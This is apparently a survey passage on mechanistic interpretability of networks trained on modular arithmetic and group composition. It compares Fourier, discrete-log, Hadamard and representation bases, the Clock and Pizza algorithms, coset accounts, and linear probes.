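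The waves suited to multiplication modulo a prime p are cosines and sines of 2πk log(a)/(p − 1), where log is the discrete logarithm. For p = 7, the successive powers of the primitive root 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. In that order, the cosine with k = 1 takes the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5, which is one smooth cycle. In the natural order from 1 to 6, its values are 1, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −1. A different primitive root would only relabel the frequencies.

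We can also calculate what such a wave looks like in the ordinary Fourier basis. Let ψ be a complex wave in the discrete logarithm, other than the constant, and set ψ(0) = 0. Its ordinary Fourier coefficient at frequency m is, up to scale,

G(m) = Σₐ ψ(a) e^(−2πima/p)

For any non-zero m, we can rename the summation variable so that ma becomes a. Since ψ(a/m) = ψ(a)/ψ(m), this gives

G(m) = G(1)/ψ(m)

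ψ(m) always has size 1, so one multiplicative frequency has coefficients of equal size at all non-zero additive frequencies. No additive frequency stood out in *The Discrete-Log Clock* because the cosine and sine of one multiplicative frequency, in equal amounts, give a flat additive spectrum.

Gromov found that his networks could learn multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights. For non-zero inputs, we can get one from his construction for addition by replacing a, b and c with their discrete logarithms and the modulus p with p − 1.

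### One activation profile in three orders

If the wrong basis makes the structure hard to see, an analyst using it should notice the structure later in training. Sivasankar tested this on 60 two-layer transformers, 20 each for multiplication modulo 59, 97 and 113. The test changed only the order in which the analysis listed the answers.

For each of the 512 neurons in the first MLP, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all non-zero inputs with the same answer. The result is a profile, with one value for each answer. A Fourier transform of the profile then gives the neuron's strongest frequency. If s is the share of neurons that have the most common strongest frequency, and R is the number of possible frequencies, the score is

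(s − 1/R)/(1 − 1/R)

The score is 1 when all the neurons agree and 0 when they are spread evenly. Sivasankar computed it for the same profiles in discrete-log order, natural order and 20 random orders, and recorded when each score first reached 0.5.

The discrete-log score was the first to rise above 0.5 in all 60 networks. When the score also had to stay above 0.5 for 500 steps, it was first in 59.

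But a fixed threshold favours the discrete-log order, because untrained networks already score higher in it. At p = 97, the 95th percentile of untrained networks' scores was 0.24 in discrete-log order and 0.05 in natural order, so the discrete-log score had to rise by 0.26 to reach the threshold and the natural-order score by 0.45. Sivasankar repeated the comparison with thresholds that required the same rise above each order's own untrained level. The discrete-log score still reached its threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks at every prime, for every rise from 0.10 to 0.35.

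The smaller rises are the fairer test because the higher thresholds are close to the maximum score in the other orders. Even if every neuron carried the same multiplicative wave, the score in those orders would be only about 0.35 to 0.40. At a rise of 0.10, the closest result was 16 networks to 4, in the comparison with the natural order at p = 59. The effect is still clear, though weaker than it appears from the result of 60 out of 60.

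An analyst who used random noise as the baseline, rather than untrained networks, would see structure in a network that had learned nothing. At p = 97, the 95th percentile for noise profiles in discrete-log order was only 0.023, about a tenth of the level for untrained networks. Sivasankar suggests that the averaging creates the structure in untrained networks, because grouping inputs by their product already amounts to a convolution for multiplication, but has not tested the idea.

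Of the 39 networks at p = 59 and p = 97 whose discrete-log score reached its threshold and stayed there, 35 did so after memorising the training data but before generalising. At p = 113, only 12 of 20 did. An early rise doesn't establish that the analyst has detected the circuit forming. Networks always memorise before they grok, as they did in all 179 runs that grokked in the study, so any quantity that changes during memorisation will also change before grokking. The time at which the score rose was also only weakly correlated with when the network grokked (rank correlation 0.18). Comparing orders avoids the problem of memorisation preceding grokking, because the network memorises at the same time whichever order the analyst uses.

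The paper replaces an earlier version, and Sivasankar withdraws several of the earlier claims. The first version described agreement between neurons as a cause of grokking, but its experiment intervened on weight decay, not on the agreement. It also called the score the earliest available predictor of the Fourier circuit, although memorisation comes earlier, and its significance test compared the result with a distribution that had almost no spread. Finally, it reported that the signal came late in multiplication and treated this as a fact about the operation. The signal appeared late because Sivasankar had averaged the activations over inputs with the same a + b, which is not the answer to a multiplication problem.

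The importance of the measured layer is also uncertain. In one earlier network trained on addition, removing the first MLP lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The structure in that layer may therefore contribute little to the main computation.

### Weight updates and x² + y²

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, looked for the same structure in how training changes the weights. Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97 and found the main directions in which the attention weights moved over 20 consecutive updates. Xu then pushed the weights slightly along one direction and recorded how much the residual stream changed for every input pair. After averaging these changes over pairs with the same answer, Xu calculated the share of the variation at the strongest frequency.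 An even spread across frequencies would give 0.021.

For addition, the share reached 0.40 in the ordinary Fourier basis. For multiplication in that basis, it was at most 0.11, and the three main directions peaked at different frequencies. In discrete-log order, all three peaked at frequency 29, and the first direction's share rose from 0.054 to 0.32. As a control, the same reordering was applied to addition and cut its share to between 0.2 and 0.3 of its original value, so discrete-log order doesn't simply make everything look more regular. Still, a share of 0.40 leaves most of the variation at other frequencies. Xu's evidence therefore shows which basis fits each operation better, but neither fits closely.

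Xu then tried a² + b², which the networks also learned, and found no good basis among five candidates. One of them used the fact that 22² = −1 modulo 97, so that

a² + b² = (a + 22b)(a − 22b)

This turns the task into multiplication, so discrete logarithms apply. In all five bases, the strongest frequency's share was only about 0.10 to 0.15, no higher than for less important directions of the weight updates. Since a² + b² also equals (a + b)² − 2ab, Xu tested whether the network combines addition with multiplication. Products of additive and multiplicative waves raised the explained variance from about 4% to only 16%.

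Gromov's construction gives a harmonic solution for a² + b² if the input weights are cos(2πka²/p + φ₁) and cos(2πkb²/p + φ₂). He reports that training also finds these solutions, though in a simpler network than Xu's. On subtraction, Xu's measure found the main directions no more concentrated than the less important ones, even though the ordinary waves fit subtraction, because a − b is a plus the negative of b. Xu's negative result for a² + b² may therefore come from the measure, or the transformer may use a different solution from Gromov's.

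The other operations a network learns may also affect which basis fits. When Xu trained one network on addition, multiplication and a² + b² together, the share for a² + b² at frequency 26, the main frequency in the addition network, rose from 0.09 to 0.20.

### XOR and the Hadamard basis

XOR compares two binary numbers digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. It is addition modulo 2 in each digit, with no carrying. For each k, define

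H_k(a) = (−1)ⁿ

where n is the number of places in which both k and a have a 1. Then H_k(a XOR b) = H_k(a)H_k(b), so these functions do for XOR what waves do for addition. Take k = 11, a = 01 and b = 11 in binary. Here H_k(a) = −1 and H_k(b) = 1. The XOR of a and b is 10, and H_k(10) = −1, as it should be. Together the functions form the *Hadamard basis*, whose entries are all 1 or −1.

Wang and colleagues derived this basis from the table of correct answers for numbers from 0 to 63, and then trained a network on the task. As training went on, more neurons had weights concentrated on a single Hadamard function, with each neuron using the same function in both sets of its input weights and in its output weights. The neurons that grew large tended to be the concentrated ones. This partly answers the complaint about hindsight, since the argument from diagonalisation gave the right basis for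 a new operation. XOR is a fairly easy case, though, because it is commutative and its characters were already well known.

### When the order of the inputs matters

Numbers under addition, non-zero numbers under multiplication and binary strings under XOR are all *groups*, which are sets with an operation that is associative, has an identity element and can be undone. In these examples, the order in which two elements are combined doesn't affect the result. Permutations also form groups, but swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making the swaps in reverse order. No basis can diagonalise all the shifts of a group where order matters, because diagonal matrices commute.

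The remedy is to replace numbers with matrices. A *representation* assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g so that ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). It is *irreducible* if no change of basis splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. For example, the six permutations of three objects have three irreducible representations. The first sends every permutation to 1, and the second sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. The third sends each permutation to the 2 × 2 matrix of a rotation or reflection of a triangle. The entries of these matrices give 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 functions on the group, the number needed for a basis. The irreducible representations of a commutative group are all one-dimensional, and for addition modulo p they are the complex waves.

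The Fourier algorithm has a counterpart for any group. Give each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If c is the correct answer, the product is the identity matrix and the trace has its largest possible value, the dimension of ρ. For addition, the real part of this score is cos(w(a + b − c)). Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reported that networks trained on group composition do build their circuits from irreducible representations.

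Two theoretical results support this. Morwani and colleagues extend their margin argument to groups whose representations can be written with real numbers. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers every finite group. It shows that, under an idealised form of gradient descent from random weights, each neuron almost surely ends up with one irreducible representation ρ, together with its complex conjugate. The neuron's weights also take the simple form f(g) = uᵀρ(g)v for some vectors u and v, whereas a general function could use all the entries of ρ(g) independently. Like the theory for addition, this result assumes that the network has squared activations and trains on the complete table.

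Sivasankar also compared bases on six groups, with 20 networks for each, using irreducible representations instead of frequencies. With a fixed threshold, the representations revealed structure before random orders did in at least 19 of the 20 networks on every group. With equal rises, this result held in every test on four groups and in seven of ten tests on a fifth, the pairs of numbers modulo 5. It held in no test on D16, the group of 32 rotations and reflections of a regular 16-sided polygon.

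The score partly explains the D16 exception, because for non-commutative groups it counts only representations with more than one dimension. In D16 networks, about half of the variation in the neurons' profiles was in one-dimensional representations, compared with 15% in untrained networks. Neurons that share a one-dimensional representation have the same profile up to scale, so they agree in any order. Adding these representations to the score moved the result in the expected direction, but not significantly.

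The order in which the dataset listed the elements was a weak control in these experiments. It happened to be close to the right basis for five of the six groups, where it did about as well as the irreducible representations. Only the permutations of five objects showed a clear difference. The earlier drafts also had a numerical problem. For real data, a complex wave and its conjugate always have equal power, so rounding errors determined which of the two counted as a neuron's strongest. On one group, a layer with perfect agreement scored 0.52 instead of 1 as a result.

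### Representations or cosets?

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a different account of networks that compose permutations. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the group, such as all the permutations that leave object 1 in place. A *coset* of a subgroup H is the set of all products gh for one fixed g and every h in H. For this subgroup, each coset contains the permutations that send object 1 to one particular place. A network that computes where the composition sends each object has enough information to determine the answer.

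A network with ReLU can test for a coset without multiplying any matrices. Let ab mean b followed by a, and give each place a different number. One neuron can take the number of the place to which b sends object 1 and subtract the number of the place that a sends to place k. The difference is zero exactly when ab sends object 1 to k. A second neuron can use the same difference with the opposite sign, so that at least one of the two is active whenever ab does not send object 1 to k. The output weights then lower the score of every candidate that sends object 1 to k. Together, such pairs for every object and every place lower the score of every wrong candidate without lowering that of the correct one.

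Stander and colleagues counted these circuits in networks trained on permutations of five and of six objects. Every network had at least a few neurons for the subgroups that keep one object in place, and networks that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup usually relied on this kind. Every network also had a few neurons, but only a few, that separated even from odd permutations, since these neurons cannot identify the answer by themselves. Many networks mixed several subgroups, including some that only one or two neurons used.

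At the level of the basis, the two accounts are compatible. Suppose a neuron's weights have the form f(g) = uᵀρ(g)v from the theorem of He and colleagues, and every h in some subgroup leaves v unchanged. Then

f(gh) = uᵀρ(g)ρ(h)v = uᵀρ(g)v = f(g)

so the weights are constant on each coset. In the triangle example, v could be the vector from the centre to corner 1, and f(g) would depend only on where g sends that corner. A coset neuron can therefore also be a neuron with a single irreducible representation. The even-odd neurons fit both descriptions in the same way.

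Finding that a neuron uses one irreducible representation therefore does not show which account is right. The number of distinct weights is more informative. For five objects, a neuron that depends only on where one object goes has at most five different weights on each side, while a general choice of u and v could give up to 120. The accounts also disagree about whether the network combines its inputs by multiplying matrices or by testing for cosets, and a Fourier transform of the weights does not show which. For addition modulo a prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and zero alone, so a coset account has to rely on approximate cosets.

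## Algorithms that share the same frequencies

Different algorithms can add numbers using sines and cosines of the same frequencies, so finding a few frequencies in a network's weights does not identify its algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed so that every token always had the same weight. Both placed the numbers on circles and answered correctly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds combine the numbers differently. They call the Fourier multiplication algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the *Clock* and the alternative the *Pizza*.

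### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms start with a and b as points on a circle at the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/p. Clock multiplies their sines and cosines to get the point at the angle w(a + b) on the same circle. Its score for a candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)).

Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points instead. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

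All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre. Adding p to the sum a + b turns the midpoint by a whole number of half-turns, which leaves it on the line. The lines for different answers cut the disc into slices, and the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. It can do this by doubling the midpoint's angle, because two points on opposite sides of the centre then end up at the same angle, w(a + b). Pizza's score for c is

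|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

To double the angle, a network needs only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation cos(2t) ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|. If the midpoint is (x, y), the network computes

u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2

and gives c the score u cos(wc) + v sin(wc). Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), eight neurons are enough for one frequency. Clock needs products of the inputs, which attention can supply. This is why Zhong and colleagues expected a network with fixed attention to find another method.

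### One sum through both algorithms

Take the earlier example of 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, where Clock's products gave the circle's point for the answer, 2. Pizza averages (−0.2225, −0.9749) and (−0.9010, −0.4339) to get (−0.5617, −0.7044). Then

u = 0.5617 − 0.7044 = −0.1427

v = (1.2662 − 0.1427)/√2 = 0.7944

and the score for 2 is (−0.1427)(−0.2225) + (0.7944)(0.9749) = 0.81. The sum 6 + 3 has the same answer, but 6 and 3 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is only 0.22 from the centre instead of 0.90.

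| Candidate | Clock, 5 + 4 | Clock, 6 + 3 | Pizza, 5 + 4 | Pizza, 6 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.12 |

Both algorithms choose 2 each time. Clock's scores depend only on the sum, but in Pizza the lead of 2 over the other answers shrinks from 0.27 to 0.07 when the inputs are far apart. On a twelve-hour clock face, Pizza fails completely for pairs of exactly opposite points. For example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10.

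### Tests that separate them

Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a − b with a ratio called *distance irrelevance*. They take the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same difference, average it over all differences, and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs. The ratio is near 0 if the difference accounts for most of the variation. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in the other. A high value is only indirect evidence for Clock, because an ideal Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, leaving no variation to measure.

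*The Clock and the Pizza* also measures *gradient symmetricity*, which compares how the logit for c responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine similarity is 1. For Clock, differentiating the score gives gradients at the angles w(c − b) and w(c − a), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. The measured averages were 0.99 with fixed attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention, so even the ordinary-attention network, which was thought to use Clock, differed noticeably from an ideal Clock.

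They also cut each network's embedding down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly and failed completely at particular values of a − b. With all three of its main circles, accuracy was 91.4%, because pairs that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on the others. When each of these circles was used alone, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%.

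To find out what affects which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. The measures changed sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became more ordinary, and wider networks switched at a point closer to ordinary attention. But only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings close enough to circles to count as either algorithm. Others placed the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

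### ReLU neurons as numerical integration

The eight-neuron circuit shows that ReLU can carry out the Pizza algorithm, but a trained network has hundreds of neurons with irregular weights. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out what these neurons do together in a fixed-attention transformer with p = 59 and 512 neurons.

Nearly every neuron has one main frequency, and its input and output waves both use it. The phases are also linked. If the input wave has phase φ, the output wave has a phase very close to 2φ, much as in Gromov's construction for squared activations. The summed output of one frequency's neurons then approximates an integral over all phases:

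∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

with φ running from −π to π. To check this, let θ = φ + w(a + b)/2. The output wave becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), and its sine part cancels by symmetry. What remains is cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

Each neuron contributes one rectangle under the curve. Its phase sets the rectangle's position, its weights set the width, and the integrand's value at that phase sets the height. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is the same for every neuron, so it multiplies the whole sum and gives Pizza's formula. The eight-neuron circuit is a coarse approximation of this integral, with phases 45 degrees apart. For 5 + 4 and the candidate 2, its rectangles add up to 0.633, about 5% more than the exact value of 0.601.

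Yip and colleagues measured errors of 3% to 5% in the trained network by trying every input. They also used the weights alone to derive a guaranteed error bound for the absolute-value part of ReLU. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. The resulting bound is 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. A bound below 100% is informative, and calculating it takes far less work than running all the inputs. However, it is about ten times the real error because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues could not calculate this cancellation efficiently.

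The phases have been described as roughly uniform. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, about what random phases would give. The accuracy therefore seems to come from many neurons and suitable widths, not from regular spacing.

The account held for most networks. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input and output frequencies matched. Those 100 networks had 358 groups of neurons with a shared frequency, and the integral's errors were below 10% in 295 of the groups.

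### A Pizza network with Clock logits

Yip and colleagues fitted both formulas to the network's logits. The Clock formula explained 98% of the variance and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the neurons seemed to be carrying out Pizza. When the researchers kept only the absolute-value part of ReLU, Clock explained 85% and Pizza 99%.

The explanation is a weaker second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. A neuron with main frequency 12, for example, usually also has a wave at 24. Together, these second waves add a term to the logits proportional to

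−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are nearly opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term favours the correct answer where Pizza is weakest. Writing t for w(a − b)/2, we can expand Pizza's extra factor in waves:

|cos t| ≈ 0.637 + 0.424 cos 2t − 0.085 cos 4t

With the right coefficient, the second term cancels the 0.424 cos 2t component. The remainder is nearly constant, so the logits look like Clock's even though the network never multiplies its inputs.

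Zhong and colleagues had already noticed circles at double the main frequencies in their fixed-attention network. Removing these "accompanying pizzas" left accuracy at 99.7%, so they suggested that the circles mattered mainly early in training. The high remaining accuracy fits Yip and colleagues' explanation, because the second waves can make the network more confident on difficult pairs without changing many answers.

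### Why explained variance can mislead

Even without such compensation, the two formulas overlap heavily. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) constructed artificial logits from each formula and fitted them with the functions from the other. The fit explained 0.81 of the variance in both directions. An analyst who fitted only the Clock formula to a network's logits and got 0.81 might well call the network a Clock, although the artificial Pizza logits gave the same value.

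We can derive this number. The Pizza logit is the Clock logit multiplied by |cos t|, whose average is 2/π and whose squared average is ½. The Clock formula captures only the constant part of this factor, and that part accounts for

(2/π)² / ½ = 8/π² ≈ 0.81

of the variance. The figure is the same in both directions because it is the squared correlation between the two sets of logits.

A better test fits the Clock waves first, then measures how much more variance the Pizza functions explain. This gain was 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits and 0.001 for random noise. Sager and colleagues applied the test to networks trained with many learning rules, each combining an optimiser with a method for computing the learning signal. The gain never exceeded 0.0012, so they found no sign of Pizza. Distance irrelevance was at least 0.976 for the main rules, which supports the same conclusion.

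The test rules out Pizza's formula for the logits, but not Pizza's method of computing them. In Yip and colleagues' network, the Clock formula explains 98% of the variance, so the Pizza functions could explain at most another 2%. That network would look close to a Clock on this test, although its neurons use absolute values of a sum. The architecture also matters. Sager and colleagues fed a and b to their networks as two separate blocks of inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had found that one-layer networks with concatenated embeddings tend to have high distance irrelevance.

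The waves also left much of the logits' variance unexplained in these networks, accounting for 57% of it with ordinary backpropagation and Adam. The fitted waves alone still classified every held-out pair correctly, so the remaining variance may not matter for the answers. But the claim that the networks share an algorithm applies only to the part that the waves describe.

### How far the trained circuit is from multiplication

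Fuentes and colleagues found that the original p = 113 transformer turns tiny circles into ellipses. They measure this distortion with the *Beltrami coefficient* μ. Its magnitude |μ| is 0 for a map that only rotates and rescales small shapes, as true multiplication does, and 1 for a map that flattens them to a line. In between, the ellipse's length-to-width ratio is (1 + |μ|)/(1 − |μ|).

The median size of μ was 0.30 to 0.45 at the five key frequencies. Before training, the median of the five values was 0.94. Planes chosen at random in the trained network's embedding space typically gave about 0.70, though three of the twenty gave values as low as those at the key frequencies. Training therefore brought the map closer to multiplication but did not make it exact.

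In the Pizza algorithm, moving the midpoint outward moves the output outward by the same amount, but moving it sideways moves the output twice as far, because the angle doubles. Small circles should therefore become ellipses twice as long as wide (|μ| = ⅓). The measured length-to-width ratios were 2.06 at k = 14 and 1.87 at k = 41, the two key frequencies that no attention head follows. They were 2.27 at k = 35 and 2.28 at k = 52, where Nanda and colleagues found that attention forms products, and 2.61 at k = 42.

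This suggests that the network usually cited as the example of Clock handles at least two of its frequencies much as Pizza would. At k = 14, the map reverses orientation only on or next to the line of opposite inputs, which also fits. The match is only suggestive, because it rests on five numbers from one network and other maps could produce the same ratio.

### Approximate cosets

If one network can mix the two methods, they may be versions of one algorithm. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that they are in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, extending the coset account from permutations to addition.

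When the modulus n is composite, the numbers from 0 to n − 1 split into exact cosets, which are sets of numbers with the same remainder modulo a factor of n. For n = 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every 6 numbers, so it has the same value across each coset modulo 6. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a number's remainders modulo coprime factors whose product is n identify it uniquely. For n = 91, a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10, the only number in both cosets.

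For a prime modulus, the account relies on *approximate cosets*, sets of numbers on which a wave has similar values. At p = 113 and k = 14, the wave almost repeats every 8 numbers, so −24, −16, −8, 0, 8, 16 and 24 all have cosines between 0.986 and 1. In the *approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem* that McCracken and colleagues propose, each frequency gives high scores to one approximate coset containing the answer, and adding the scores across frequencies singles out the answer because it is the only number that scores high at every frequency.

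They also calculate how many frequencies this takes. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random with equal weight. The correct answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough. Multiplying the modulus n by ten raises the number to only eight, because it grows with the logarithm of n. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly logarithmically with n, except in networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs. Those networks used all the frequencies, as the margin theorem of Morwani and colleagues predicts. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

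They support the claim of one shared algorithm with evidence from the neurons. In networks with fixed attention, with ordinary attention and with no attention, the inputs to first-layer neurons were close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

Each fit is a sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing the neurons with these fits usually left accuracy unchanged. If a network had multiplied its inputs before the neurons, as Clock requires, the neurons' inputs should have contained products. With n = 66, networks were also more likely to learn frequencies with exact cosets, although they often learned only one of these alongside frequencies without exact cosets.

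McCracken and colleagues compare their account to breadth-first search, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. The comparison is fair at that level of detail, which is quite coarse. Any single wave is large on some approximate coset, so finding such a coset adds little to finding a single-frequency neuron. Approximate cosets can also be very large. A wave at k = 14 is positive on 57 of the 113 numbers, whereas knowing a number's exact remainder modulo 7 rules out six numbers in seven. The Clock and Pizza formulas make more specific predictions, such as different leads for 5 + 4 and 6 + 3.

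### One shape for both networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and deny that the two architectures learn different circuits at all. They take all the neurons of one frequency and plot their inputs, before ReLU, for every pair (a, b). The points form a *manifold*, a continuous shape such as a disc or the surface of a ball, and its form depends on the phases. If every neuron uses the same phase for a and b, its input is

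cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb)

The inputs of every neuron in the group depend only on the two sums in brackets, which are twice the coordinates of Pizza's midpoint, so the points fill a disc. If the phases for a and b are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, the cosine and sine of wa and of wb, and the points lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Clock's circle of points at w(a + b) can't appear in either case, because it requires products of these cosines and sines.

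Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In one frequency group from each network, two principal components explained over 99% of the variance, and both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza formed a disc. In a network that receives the embeddings of a and b side by side, four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as they would for a torus. The neurons of the supposed Clock also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report similar results across hundreds of circuits and conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

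The evidence against a clean division is convincing, especially since it comes from the original networks, but the conclusion that Clock never arises seems too strong. In the original p = 113 transformer, two attention heads form products, so at least some multiplication happens before the neurons. The two published networks also differ greatly in distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity. Networks can share a disc and still differ on these two measures, because the disc describes only the neurons' inputs for real tokens. Distance irrelevance depends on the final logits, and the gradients depend on how the network responds to small changes that no token produces.

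### Is there one right decomposition?

The dispute over Clock and Pizza concerns networks that are large for this problem. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could enumerate candidate explanations, and found many incompatible explanations that passed the same causal tests. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable* because even complete data fit more than one answer.

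A network for XOR of two binary inputs x and y shows how this can happen. Let

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)

h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

One analyst reads the neurons directly and concludes that h₁ counts the ones, h₂ detects that both inputs are 1 (AND), and the network subtracts twice AND from the count. Another analyst uses the coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂. Because h₁ − h₂ is 1 whenever at least one input is 1 (OR), this analyst concludes that the network computes OR minus AND.

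Both accounts correctly predict the results of interventions. For the input (1, 1), the activations are (2, 1) and the output is 0. If the first analyst sets AND to 0 and holds the count at 2, the output becomes 2. If the second analyst sets AND to 0 and holds OR at 1, the activations become (1, 0) and the output becomes 1. The analysts disagree about what removing AND does because they hold different variables fixed.

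People who hope for one true decomposition can reply that these tests are too weak. ReLU acts on h₁ and h₂ separately, so a rule that favours axes with their own nonlinearity would select the count and AND. The interaction basis described earlier is another attempt to choose the axes by a rule. Such rules produce a single answer more often, but they need a justification that the network's behaviour doesn't provide.

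The alternative is explanatory pluralism, the view that several decompositions of one network can be correct for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues suggest a version of this view, in which an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Pluralism fits much of the work on modular addition, where an analyst can accept three descriptions of the same network. Pizza describes what a layer computes, numerical integration describes how its neurons compute it, and approximate cosets describe something that many networks have in common.

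Pluralism is less convincing when two accounts predict different results for the same fully specified experiment. In a network with one frequency, Clock and Pizza can't both give the correct lead for 6 + 3. Their overlap of 0.81 makes them hard to distinguish with a summary score, but this weakness of the score is not a reason to accept both.

The neurons in a circuit are a further source of variety. Sager and colleagues trained networks with 256 neurons in the measured layer on addition modulo 31, and counted how many neurons were effectively in use with

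(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

where aⱼ is the size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Backpropagation with Adam and weight decay used about 154. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong learning signal, the number rose to about 254, while the frequency tests still indicated the same kind of computation. Test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. In wider networks that were equally accurate at the start, removing neurons until accuracy fell to 95% left between 33 and 98 neurons with the ordinary rule and between 138 and 229 with equal signals. A claim about how many neurons modular addition needs therefore depends on how someone trained the network, even if the frequencies and the algorithm do not.

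## Directions defined by probes

Analysts can look for a particular quantity in a layer's activations by fitting a *probe*, a simple model that predicts the quantity from those activations. They calculate the quantity for every input and use the results as labels. The weights of a linear probe define a direction or a subspace in neuron space, so probing yields an activation-side basis. That basis depends on the labels and the fitting method as well as on the network.

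### Three kinds of linear probe

Let A be the activation table and F a table of labels, with one row per input. A linear probe predicts F with AW + b, where W holds the weights and b is a constant for each label. Ordinary least squares chooses W and b to minimise the sum of squared errors,

‖AW + b − F‖²

and ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights:

‖AW + b − F‖² + λ‖W‖²

When the labels are categories, researchers often put the predictions through a softmax and minimise the cross-entropy, the loss that also trains the network.

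A *scalar probe* has one column of labels, such as cos(w(a + b)), and its weights form one direction. A *residue probe* has p columns, one for each possible answer. The entry in column c is 1 if a + b leaves remainder c when divided by p and 0 otherwise, and the probe's answer is the column with the highest prediction. A *circular probe* has two columns, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)). It maps each activation vector to a point in the plane whose angle gives a position on the circle. Researchers also apply circular probes to language models' representations of numbers.

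In the two-neuron layer for p = 5, where h₁ = f + g and h₂ = f − g, a circular probe for *a* recovers f = (h₁ + h₂)/2 and g = (h₁ − h₂)/2. These are the axes that made the layer easy to read earlier.

### Decoding a label and using it

The probe for g in that layer is perfect, even though the layer's output does not depend on g. A successful probe shows that an analyst can decode the label. It is a stronger claim that the network reads this direction, meaning that the activations vary along it in normal operation and the later weights pass that variation on. Whether changing the activation along the direction changes the output is a separate matter again. The three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, which maps x to (x, 0, x) and computes 2h₂ + h₃, separates all three:

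| Neuron | Can an analyst decode x? | Does it carry x to the output? | Does forcing a new value change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | yes | no | no |
| h₂ | no | no | yes |
| h₃ | yes | yes | yes |

In larger networks, changing a direction that carries a signal can have little effect, because other components compensate for the change.

In language models too, a probe can decode information that the model does not use to choose its next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which learned features of Gemma 2 2B contributed to a probe for toxic content and which contributed to the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the token. Removing those that mattered only to the token changed the token every time and lowered the probe's score by 0.7. The test covers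 one token, so the model might still use the information about toxicity later in the text.

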